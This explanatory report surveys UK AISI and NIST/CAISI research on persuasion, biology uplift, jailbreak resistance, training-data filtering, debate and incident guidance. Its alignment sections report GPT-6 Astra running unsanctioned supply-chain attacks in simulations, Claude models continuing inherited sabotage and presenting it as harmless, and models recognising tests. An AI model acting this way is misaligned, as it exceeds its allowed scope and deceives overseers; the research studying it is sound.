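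Researchers outside the institute have published more detail, and their results differ sharply between computer and laboratory tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted biology problems on a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The research group Active Site ran a larger trial in a physical laboratory, with 153 novices over eight weeks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to AI did not significantly improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, although AI users tended to get further through the individual procedures. Both groups in this trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is handling the material, since people learn that better by watching than by reading.

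The trial couldn't rule out a useful effect because so few people in either group finished the main sequence. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Still, the trial is a good reason not to treat a high score on written questions, or even a feasible protocol, as proof that a novice could do the work. UK AISI's more optimistic laboratory finding may reflect easier tasks or more persistent participants, but outsiders can't tell without the numbers.

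### The political persuasion study

The institute has published far more about whether chatbots can change political opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, it worked with university colleagues to run three online experiments involving 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), has detailed figures.

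Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the groups' average final ratings. Conversations also moved opinion significantly more than a fixed message written by AI.

The average effect was 9.4 percentage points overall and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among those who had disagreed. These figures are average movements along a scale of agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

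Larger models persuaded better, but how developers trained and instructed them mattered more. The researchers estimated that using ten times more computing power in a model's main training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points because of changes in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its main training. The researchers also built a reward model, a model trained on 56,283 of the study's conversations to predict which replies would persuade. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and the reward model picked one. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which suggests that a group without much money could build a persuasive chatbot.

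Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, a larger gain than storytelling or moral appeals produced. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* stresses that tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions.

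The researchers had another AI model check 466,769 of those claims, after confirming that its ratings broadly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate overall. In the most persuasive set-ups, though, models made about 22 claims per conversation instead of the usual six or so, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
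|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to invent facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row is evidence that false claims did not cause the persuasion. AISI has suggested that models told to produce many facts may run out of good ones. If so, the loss of accuracy may not be permanent. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the institute's study, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. That was only one model, but it shows that fact-checking may not detect the persuasion that governments are worried about.

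### What the study doesn't prove about elections

The participants were paid to pay attention, whereas a real campaign would first have to get busy voters to hold a long political discussion with its chatbot. A voter also chooses between parties and candidates on many issues at once, hears from the other side, and may not vote at all. A shift in one rating a few minutes after one conversation therefore can't be converted into a number of votes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment published in November 2026, found little effect over that period, which is a strong reason for caution about the larger effects measured in surveys.

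Researchers at UK AISI and several universities have since measured actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a model about a real petition or, in the control group, about something non-political. They counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

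The methods that were best at changing opinions were not the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on actions, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link. The results for the fact-heavy approach are stronger evidence. It was among the best at changing opinions but raised petition signing the least of eight approaches, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix techniques. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

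A campaign might therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and these participants, too, were paid to have the conversation. It is still unclear whether a chatbot could get somebody to go to a polling station.

Most voters who consult a chatbot use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. It then ran randomised trials, in which using AI increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost the same amount as internet search did. AISI acknowledged that other studies had found different results.

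### Emotional reliance on AI

Surveys alone can't establish whether AI companions make people lonely or lonely people seek them out. To address this, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) from UK AISI, Oxford and other organisations randomly assigned people to chatbots of different warmth. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. By varying its strength, they made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship.

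In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

Participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale after the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The gap in attachment widened over the month, with people who used the friendlier versions reporting an average of 6 points more sadness at the end of their conversations. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health from four weeks of use. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

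Six points of self-reported sadness is far from addiction, and much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily chats. Four weeks is also short compared with how long some people use companion apps. Companies often train models on people's immediate preferences, so the more useful finding for developers is that first impressions overestimate how much people will later like a very friendly chatbot.

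Such use is already common. Before the trial began, 33% of the 2,028 participants said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% said they did so daily. Most used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. AISI also studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a companion service, and found that one outage raised posting to more than 30 times the usual rate. Many people there described withdrawal symptoms, although people who post there are probably among the most attached users.

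### Why governments can do this work, and why it is slow

These trials are expensive. At an illustrative £3 each, payments to the 76,977 people in the persuasion study would alone have come to about £230,000. UK AISI can afford that, and it has no product whose sales a bad result would hurt. With help from security-cleared scientists, it can also choose a harmless laboratory task that tests the same skill as a real step towards a weapon, which few universities could do on their own.

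A committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, another at MIT and the institute's own research assurance board all approved the persuasion study. Outside review is especially valuable when a government studies how to change its own citizens' political opinions. The researchers also registered their plans in advance and published their code, so others can check that they didn't pick the most striking results afterwards.

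But these experiments are slow, whereas an automated test of a new model can take only days. The persuasion study took a year from its first participants to publication in *Science*. The RAND cyber trial began in September 2025, and its results appeared on 28 May 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable at hacking than any of the models RAND listed.

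More staff would shorten only part of the delay, because they cannot make cells grow faster or shorten a four-week trial of attachment. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small laboratory pilot for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) and warned that such studies are hard to carry out well and can take months to plan and run.

An institute could save some time by keeping the tasks, ethics approvals and recruitment ready, and adding a new AI group whenever a much stronger model appears. Reusing the old control group as well would give up random assignment between the groups being compared. Search engines are also adding AI answers, so an "internet only" group from 2024 may no longer represent what a novice can do without a chatbot.

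## Research on safeguards and alignment

Capability tests and human trials can show how much harm a model might help someone do, but not how to prevent it. UK AISI took up prevention gradually. It was already testing safeguards when it published its first technical results in May 2024. That August, it announced work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In March 2025, it set out an approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. It now lists developing and testing protections as part of its job.

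Safeguards protect against people who want to misuse a model. If they are weak, the model can help a criminal by following their instructions. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. A badly aligned model can misbehave even when no user wants to cause harm, as Mythos 5 did in a UK AISI test in July 2026.

### Timing the attackers

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must extract forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

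In its trends report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as an improvement "between model generations". The figure comes from one pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not establish the general trend that this wording suggests.

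The institute's other results varied much more. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, and the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The most important factor was how much effort the company had put into its defences.

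UK AISI's experts later spent six hours on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which is close to the better of the two biology results. This is probably progress, since the institute had found protections outside biology much easier to break.

Expert hours are a sensible unit because they relate to the effort an attack would take, and a novice would presumably need far longer. But finding a weakness is partly luck, and testers get faster with practice even if the defences stay the same. Automation is a bigger problem. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, testers will need to report how much computing it uses as well as their own hours.

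The institute passes its findings to the developers. Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said companies use such findings to strengthen their safeguards. A count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of the benefit because fixing one may leave another that is just as easy to exploit. Comparing how long experts need to get past the safeguards before and after a fix would be more informative.

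### Deep Ignorance

Safeguards of this kind do little for open-weight models because users can remove them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. UK AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, collaborated on the project.

The researchers first searched the training text for terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the text contained fewer than two of these terms and was kept without further review. In the stricter version of the filter, they discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and those it classified as harmless were restored. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

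They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. Training from scratch is expensive, but it lets researchers compare models that differ only in their training data, which outsiders can't do with a company's finished model.

To test the models for dangerous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology as a proxy. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model rated each answer separately.

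In the harder format, the filtered models scored near chance, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 more training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted this training, while safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these later safeguards, disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, but it quickly failed after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same training did not undo the effect of filtering, which fits the idea that later safeguards mostly hide knowledge the model still has.

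The filter could not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtered models answered questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information used together. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

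An attack of ten thousand steps is also fairly short. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, which is more likely to stop an individual than a state. Their models were small and not trained to follow instructions, and they did not test whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the biology that remained in its training data. UK AISI's later study of protein models raised doubts that are another reason not to rely on filtering alone.

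Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can show without specialist knowledge, so it offers little help with alignment.

### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

Developers usually train a model by rewarding answers that people or other models judge to be good. This method fails when nobody can judge the answer. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* uses the term "scalable oversight" for work on tasks where human evaluation is limited by expertise, cost or time.

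Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as one solution in 2018, before Irving joined the institute. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge decides which one won. Suppose one system presents a calculation of 1,024 steps and the other says the result is wrong. The second system identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds only one step remains. The judge can check that step even if the whole calculation would have been too much to check. If this works in general, lying is a losing strategy, and training through debate should make models more honest.

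In 2025 Irving and others at UK AISI published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. It depends on four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that a good debater is mostly honest, that the model stays honest once in use, and that the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. The second claim is hard to establish even in theory. A dishonest debater might make an argument so tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. Irving has helped develop a version of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions, but real arguments may not satisfy them.

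The institute's persuasion study is another reason for caution, because its most persuasive chatbots made more false claims. But those chatbots had no opponent to correct them, and debate relies on one.

### An alignment test of GPT-6 Astra

Most of UK AISI's published alignment tests examine how current models behave. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether it would act as Mythos 5 had in July. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated the whole environment, so GPT-6 Astra could not affect any real system. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation.

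In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, though it faced fewer tests.

The testers then made it clearer that any target not listed was out of bounds. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). The drop is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the runs repeated the same scenarios. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but the model still sometimes broke them in these scenarios.

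GPT-6 Astra often asked permission before it attacked. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes took this as permission even after noting that no human had written the reply. The reply was ambiguous, so the design of the test may explain some of the attacks. But agents in real use also work for long periods with nobody to answer them.

### When a model suspects a test

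AISI's main reservation was that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model may attack more freely if it believes nothing is real or hold back if it believes it is being tested.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while acting as research assistants inside an AI company. It found no sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility, unprompted, that it was being tested in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

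The researchers also looked for what let models identify the tests. They took records of UK AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and simulated the same tasks. When asked to pick out the simulated version, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real work. The tasks themselves seem to have aroused suspicion, so making the simulated workplace more realistic won't be enough. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion matters less if real work of the same kind would make a model equally suspicious.

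By April 2026 the institute had tested four newer Claude models on 297 scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reported no sabotage initiated by the models. In a second test, each model took over a task in which an earlier agent had already begun sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview took over from an agent that had reasoned about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless, contrary to its own reasoning, in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

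All four models could reliably identify the scenarios as tests when asked. The clean results make it unlikely that these models sabotage research at every opportunity, but a model that does so only when it is confident nobody is checking would also pass. OpenAI cautioned more generally in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

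The difficulty has since grown, along with other obstacles to oversight. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. That figure comes from different tests, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. At that level, though, testers have almost no runs for comparison in which the model doesn't suspect a test.

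### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also pays outsiders to work on alignment. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million in funding, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners include the Canadian and Australian institutes, research funders, charities, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

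The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to them. The project also offered investment from private funders and, according to the technology news site DIGIT, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

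AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two problems applicants can work on: preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try to. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in readable language. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose outcome is easier to predict.

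£27 million would pay for about 160 researchers at UK AISI's top rate for a year, by the earlier estimate of salary costs. But few professors of economics or physics would leave a university to join the civil service, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* argues that progress depends on contributions from many disciplines. Grants also let the institute fund 60 ideas at once and drop the ones that fail, which is useful because nobody knows which approach will work.

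Grants are also easy to stop. In February the UK government announced a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the institute expected it to open in the summer. But AISI later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, without giving a reason. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who need several years to work on a hard theoretical problem may find it difficult to plan around such changes.

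### Who should pay

Taxpayers could fairly object that the companies should be doing this research themselves. OpenAI gets a better product when UK AISI spends months attacking its safeguards, and any company could use a breakthrough in alignment without paying for it.

The usual argument for government research in this area is that companies underinvest in it. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Economics suggests that companies underinvest because a company that develops a method pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a method costs £1 million to develop and is worth £400,000 to each of five companies. It would be worth £2 million to them in total, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for a rival to develop it. The people harmed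 by an accident may also not be the company's customers, which gives it less reason to spend money on prevention.

*Deep Ignorance* is a good example of what public money can add. Several developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The team released its models and code for others to study.

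The government also argued at the launch that solving alignment would remove lack of trust as a barrier to AI adoption. This is a weaker case for public funding, because if trust sells AI products, companies have a commercial reason to fund the research themselves. In *Grants*, AISI asks applicants to its separate Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right condition, although it is hard to check.

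The objection is stronger against testing one company's safeguards, since that company gets the detailed reports and most of the immediate benefit. The government could charge a fee, but the institute would then depend on companies for income as well as access. In return for the free work, the institute already learns how effective the safeguards are and can warn ministers when they fail.

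## NIST's measurement tradition and its guidance documents

UK AISI mostly tests models, builds software and publishes its findings as research. CAISI also tests models, but it is part of NIST, which has spent more than a century helping other organisations measure things. Much of what CAISI publishes is therefore advice for others on how to test or manage AI.

### How NIST works

NIST dates from 1901. It keeps America's official time with atomic clocks, and The National noted that it has also shaped the country's encryption, mobile phone and internet standards. It sells standard reference materials, which are samples with carefully measured properties. A laboratory that tests water for lead can buy a sample with a known lead content, measure it, and see how inaccurate its equipment is. NIST also calibrates instruments and accredits laboratories. It usually can't order anyone to use its methods,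 so it depends on industries finding them useful.

AI testers have no equivalent of the lead sample, because nobody knows exactly what any model can do. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that comes a little closer to one. The programme offers developers common data, metrics and scoring but hides the test questions from them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute questions, and NIST will run leading models on them. Hiding the questions prevents models from memorising the answers, which they may have done with the public tests in Inspect Evals.

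NIST usually releases a draft of its guidance, collects public comments and revises the text. NIST (2026) allowed less than six weeks for comments on a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and about two months for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft on adapting evaluations to different uses of AI. NIST has also tried writing "zero drafts", early texts that it hopes formal standards bodies will take up. By March 2026, it had released outlines of two, one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models.

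Much of the outside advice comes through a consortium, which began in 2024 with about 200 partners and had more than 290 by March 2026. CAISI can also get access to private tests and data through the consortium's agreements. In 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus to innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. NIST also asks the wider public for evidence. It received about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents, and more than 400 people took part in its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents.

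UK AISI, by contrast, published its 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments as research, which other researchers could use or ignore. NIST has good reason to put its guidance through extra rounds of comment, because a mistake in it may end up in the procedures of many companies, while a mistake in a paper can be corrected by the next paper. The disadvantage is that the companies expected to follow the guidance also help decide how demanding it is.

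The two institutes' work overlaps. CAISI has published research on how agents cheat on tests, and has built a simulated office suite with thousands of invented files to study how agents can be hijacked. It has also built a system that searches for attacks automatically, keeping and improving the ones that work, to measure how much effort it takes to exploit each model.

### NIST AI 800-1 on misuse

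The first long guidance document from CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), better known as NIST AI 800-1. It covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a weapon. It deals only with deliberate misuse, not with accidents or bias.

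The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* has seven objectives. Each has several practices, with recommendations for carrying them out and a list of records that would show whether a developer had done so. The table uses shortened wording from the second draft (2025).

| Objective | Example of what a developer should do |
|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, list who might misuse the model, how, and which steps it would help with |
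| Plan to manage the risk | Decide which protections each expected capability would need |
| Protect the model from unauthorised access | Require two people to approve access to the weights |
| Measure the risk | Test capabilities, and have a skilled team attack the safeguards |
| Mitigate the risk before release | Leave a margin of safety for attacks that people discover later |
| Monitor and respond to misuse | Scan for misuse automatically, then have people check what the scan finds |
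| Disclose practices | Publish test methods and results with each major version |

Much of the advice on measurement matches what UK AISI and CAISI do themselves. Developers should try to get the model's best performance, and should make allowances if a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did. They can start with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. When they hire people to attack the safeguards, they should waive the terms of service that would otherwise get those people banned.

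More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, released in January 2025, was much longer. CAISI added appendices on measurement, on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and adjusted the text to suit developers of open models. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, had asked for guidance across the whole AI value chain, and the new draft included a section for eight groups besides developers, from cloud providers to ordinary users. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), had asked CAISI to address misuse that spreads through networks of interacting AI systems, but none of the practices in the second draft covers this.

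CAISI also changed some of its central advice to developers, and made it less strict.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat, above which the risk is unacceptable | Match protections to expected capabilities, considering the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Release when risk is not under control | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
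| People who attack the safeguards | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence along with expertise and other factors |

One reasonable argument for dropping the thresholds is that a developer can't say whether a model exceeds a 1% chance of some disaster if nobody can measure that chance. But a threshold set in advance is useful because it is harder to change once a profitable model is ready, and the first draft included the thresholds in its list of records. CAISI did not remove every hard limit, since the second draft still recommends halting development if the developer can't adequately protect a dangerous model from intruders.

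The second draft also puts more weight on marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what people could already do. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of completing some attack with a search engine and 12% with a new model. The marginal risk is two percentage points. This sensibly avoids blaming a model for information available in any library. But CAISI counts existing AI models among the alternatives, which is a problem when there are many releases because each one can raise the baseline. If ten successive models each add two points, the criminal's chance rises from 10% to 30%, although no single release looked very dangerous.

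Groups with quite different views were pleased with the changes. The AI Alliance, whose members favour open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy campaigned for stricter rules, but its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. CAISI clearly read the comments, but neither statement shows who persuaded it to drop the thresholds.

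Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, but by December 2026 NIST still listed no final version. A major reason is probably that President Trump revoked the executive order behind the document five days after the second draft came out. Developers can still use the draft, but they can't tell how much of it CAISI still supports.

### Benchmarks and what an average score means

CAISI's next documents were narrower. The draft of AI 800-2 deals with automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a program can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge. CAISI wants evaluators to decide first what they are trying to find out, and then choose a benchmark that fits. Evaluators can be tempted to do the reverse, running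 a popular test and working out afterwards what the score might mean. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026.

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a research paper. It distinguishes two things a benchmark score could mean: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Future Ethics summarised the complaint about current practice, which is that evaluators leave their assumptions unstated, mix up the two kinds of accuracy, and often calculate uncertainty with a method that doesn't match the kind of accuracy they are reporting.

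In an invented example, testers ask a model ten chemistry questions, ten times each. The numbers of correct answers per question are 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1. That makes 64 out of 100, so the best estimate of both kinds of accuracy is 64%, but the two estimates have very different uncertainties.

For benchmark accuracy, the ten questions are fixed, and chance enters only because the model may answer the same question differently each time. If *pᵢ* is the share of correct answers on question *i*, with *k* questions and *n* attempts at each, the standard error is

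SE = √( Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*n* − 1) ) / *k* = √(1.14 / 9) / 10 ≈ 3.6 percentage points

For generalized accuracy, chance also enters through the choice of questions, since another ten might have been easier or harder. The standard error now depends on *s*, the standard deviation of the ten question scores, which is about 0.36:

SE = *s* / √*k* = 0.36 / √10 ≈ 11.4 percentage points

The model's accuracy, plus or minus two standard errors, is about 57–71% on these ten questions and 41–87% on chemistry questions of this kind. A common shortcut treats all 100 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100), or 4.8 points. This is too large for the fixed set of questions and much too small for the wider population of questions.

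The distinction also affects how testers should spend their money. The next table is based on the assumptions that the model's success rates stay the same and that any new questions vary in difficulty as much as the first ten.

| Test | Total answers | Standard error, these questions | Standard error, questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 10 attempts each | 100 | 3.6 points | 11.4 points |
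| 10 questions, 100 attempts each | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 10.9 points |
| 100 questions, 10 attempts each | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 3.6 points |

As in the sales-records example, if a tester wants to know how good the model is in general, repeating the old questions barely reduces the uncertainty, while adding new ones cuts it by more than two thirds. New questions take more work, though, because an expert has to write them.

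Whether to use benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy depends on the decision. A developer checking whether an update broke anything can compare the benchmark accuracy of two versions on the same questions. A government department buying a chemistry assistant needs generalized accuracy, since its staff will ask questions other than the ten in the test.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, for estimating these quantities. In a simple version, the chance *pᵢ* of a correct answer to question *i* follows

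log( *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*) ) = *a* + *uᵢ*

Here *a* reflects how good the AI model is overall and *uᵢ* how easy the question is. The testers assume the values of *uᵢ* follow a bell curve, estimate its width from the data, and average over the curve to get generalized accuracy. The method also separates variation due to differences between questions from variation due to luck between attempts. In the chemistry example, about 90% of the variation in question scores comes from real differences in difficulty, according to a simple calculation. Item response theory, which psychologists use for exams, has a similar structure.

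Estimates of difficulty can help testers find faulty questions, such as one that every model fails because its official answer is wrong. Executive Gov noted that a GLMM gives more precise estimates of uncertainty only when testers specify it correctly. If a test has many trivial questions, many impossible ones and few in between, a bell curve describes their difficulty poorly.

Statistical methods cannot fix a badly chosen set of questions. The calculation for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are like a random sample from a wider population of questions, but benchmark writers often choose questions because they are easy to score or hard for current models. Accuracy on even a thousand such questions may be a poor guide to how well a model would do the work users want done.

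### After release

AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of models in use, when people may do things with them that no tester thought of. CAISI drew on practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review to describe current monitoring and its problems, and the result is more a survey of the field than a set of instructions. The most specific advice on monitoring is still in the unfinished AI 800-1. There, CAISI tells developers to check their misuse detectors regularly, including by attacking them, and to ask the companies that distribute their models to watch for misuse too.

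CAISI's advice on incidents is newer and more practical. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

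The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. If a hacker tricks an agent with planted text, the agent's action counts as instructed, so the event is an ordinary attack and not a control incident. An agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for instance by making an unauthorised payment. The agencies also define near-misses, in which nothing went wrong but easily could have.

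UK AISI's cyber test of July 2026 would meet this definition, and several of the practices fit its mistakes closely.

| What happened in UK AISI's test | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access | Limit access, where possible to a list of approved addresses, and route it through a monitored gateway |
| The institute had not told agents to leave real people alone | State the scope of the task and any restrictions |
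| Agents used accounts that earlier agents had left | Use each test environment once, and limit communication between agents |
| Nobody monitored the test as it ran | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test the monitors |

The agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit errors in a system's configuration. This assumption is useful, since a configuration error also let Claude models reach real organisations during other tests. The agencies left some important questions for later, including how to score the severity of an incident.

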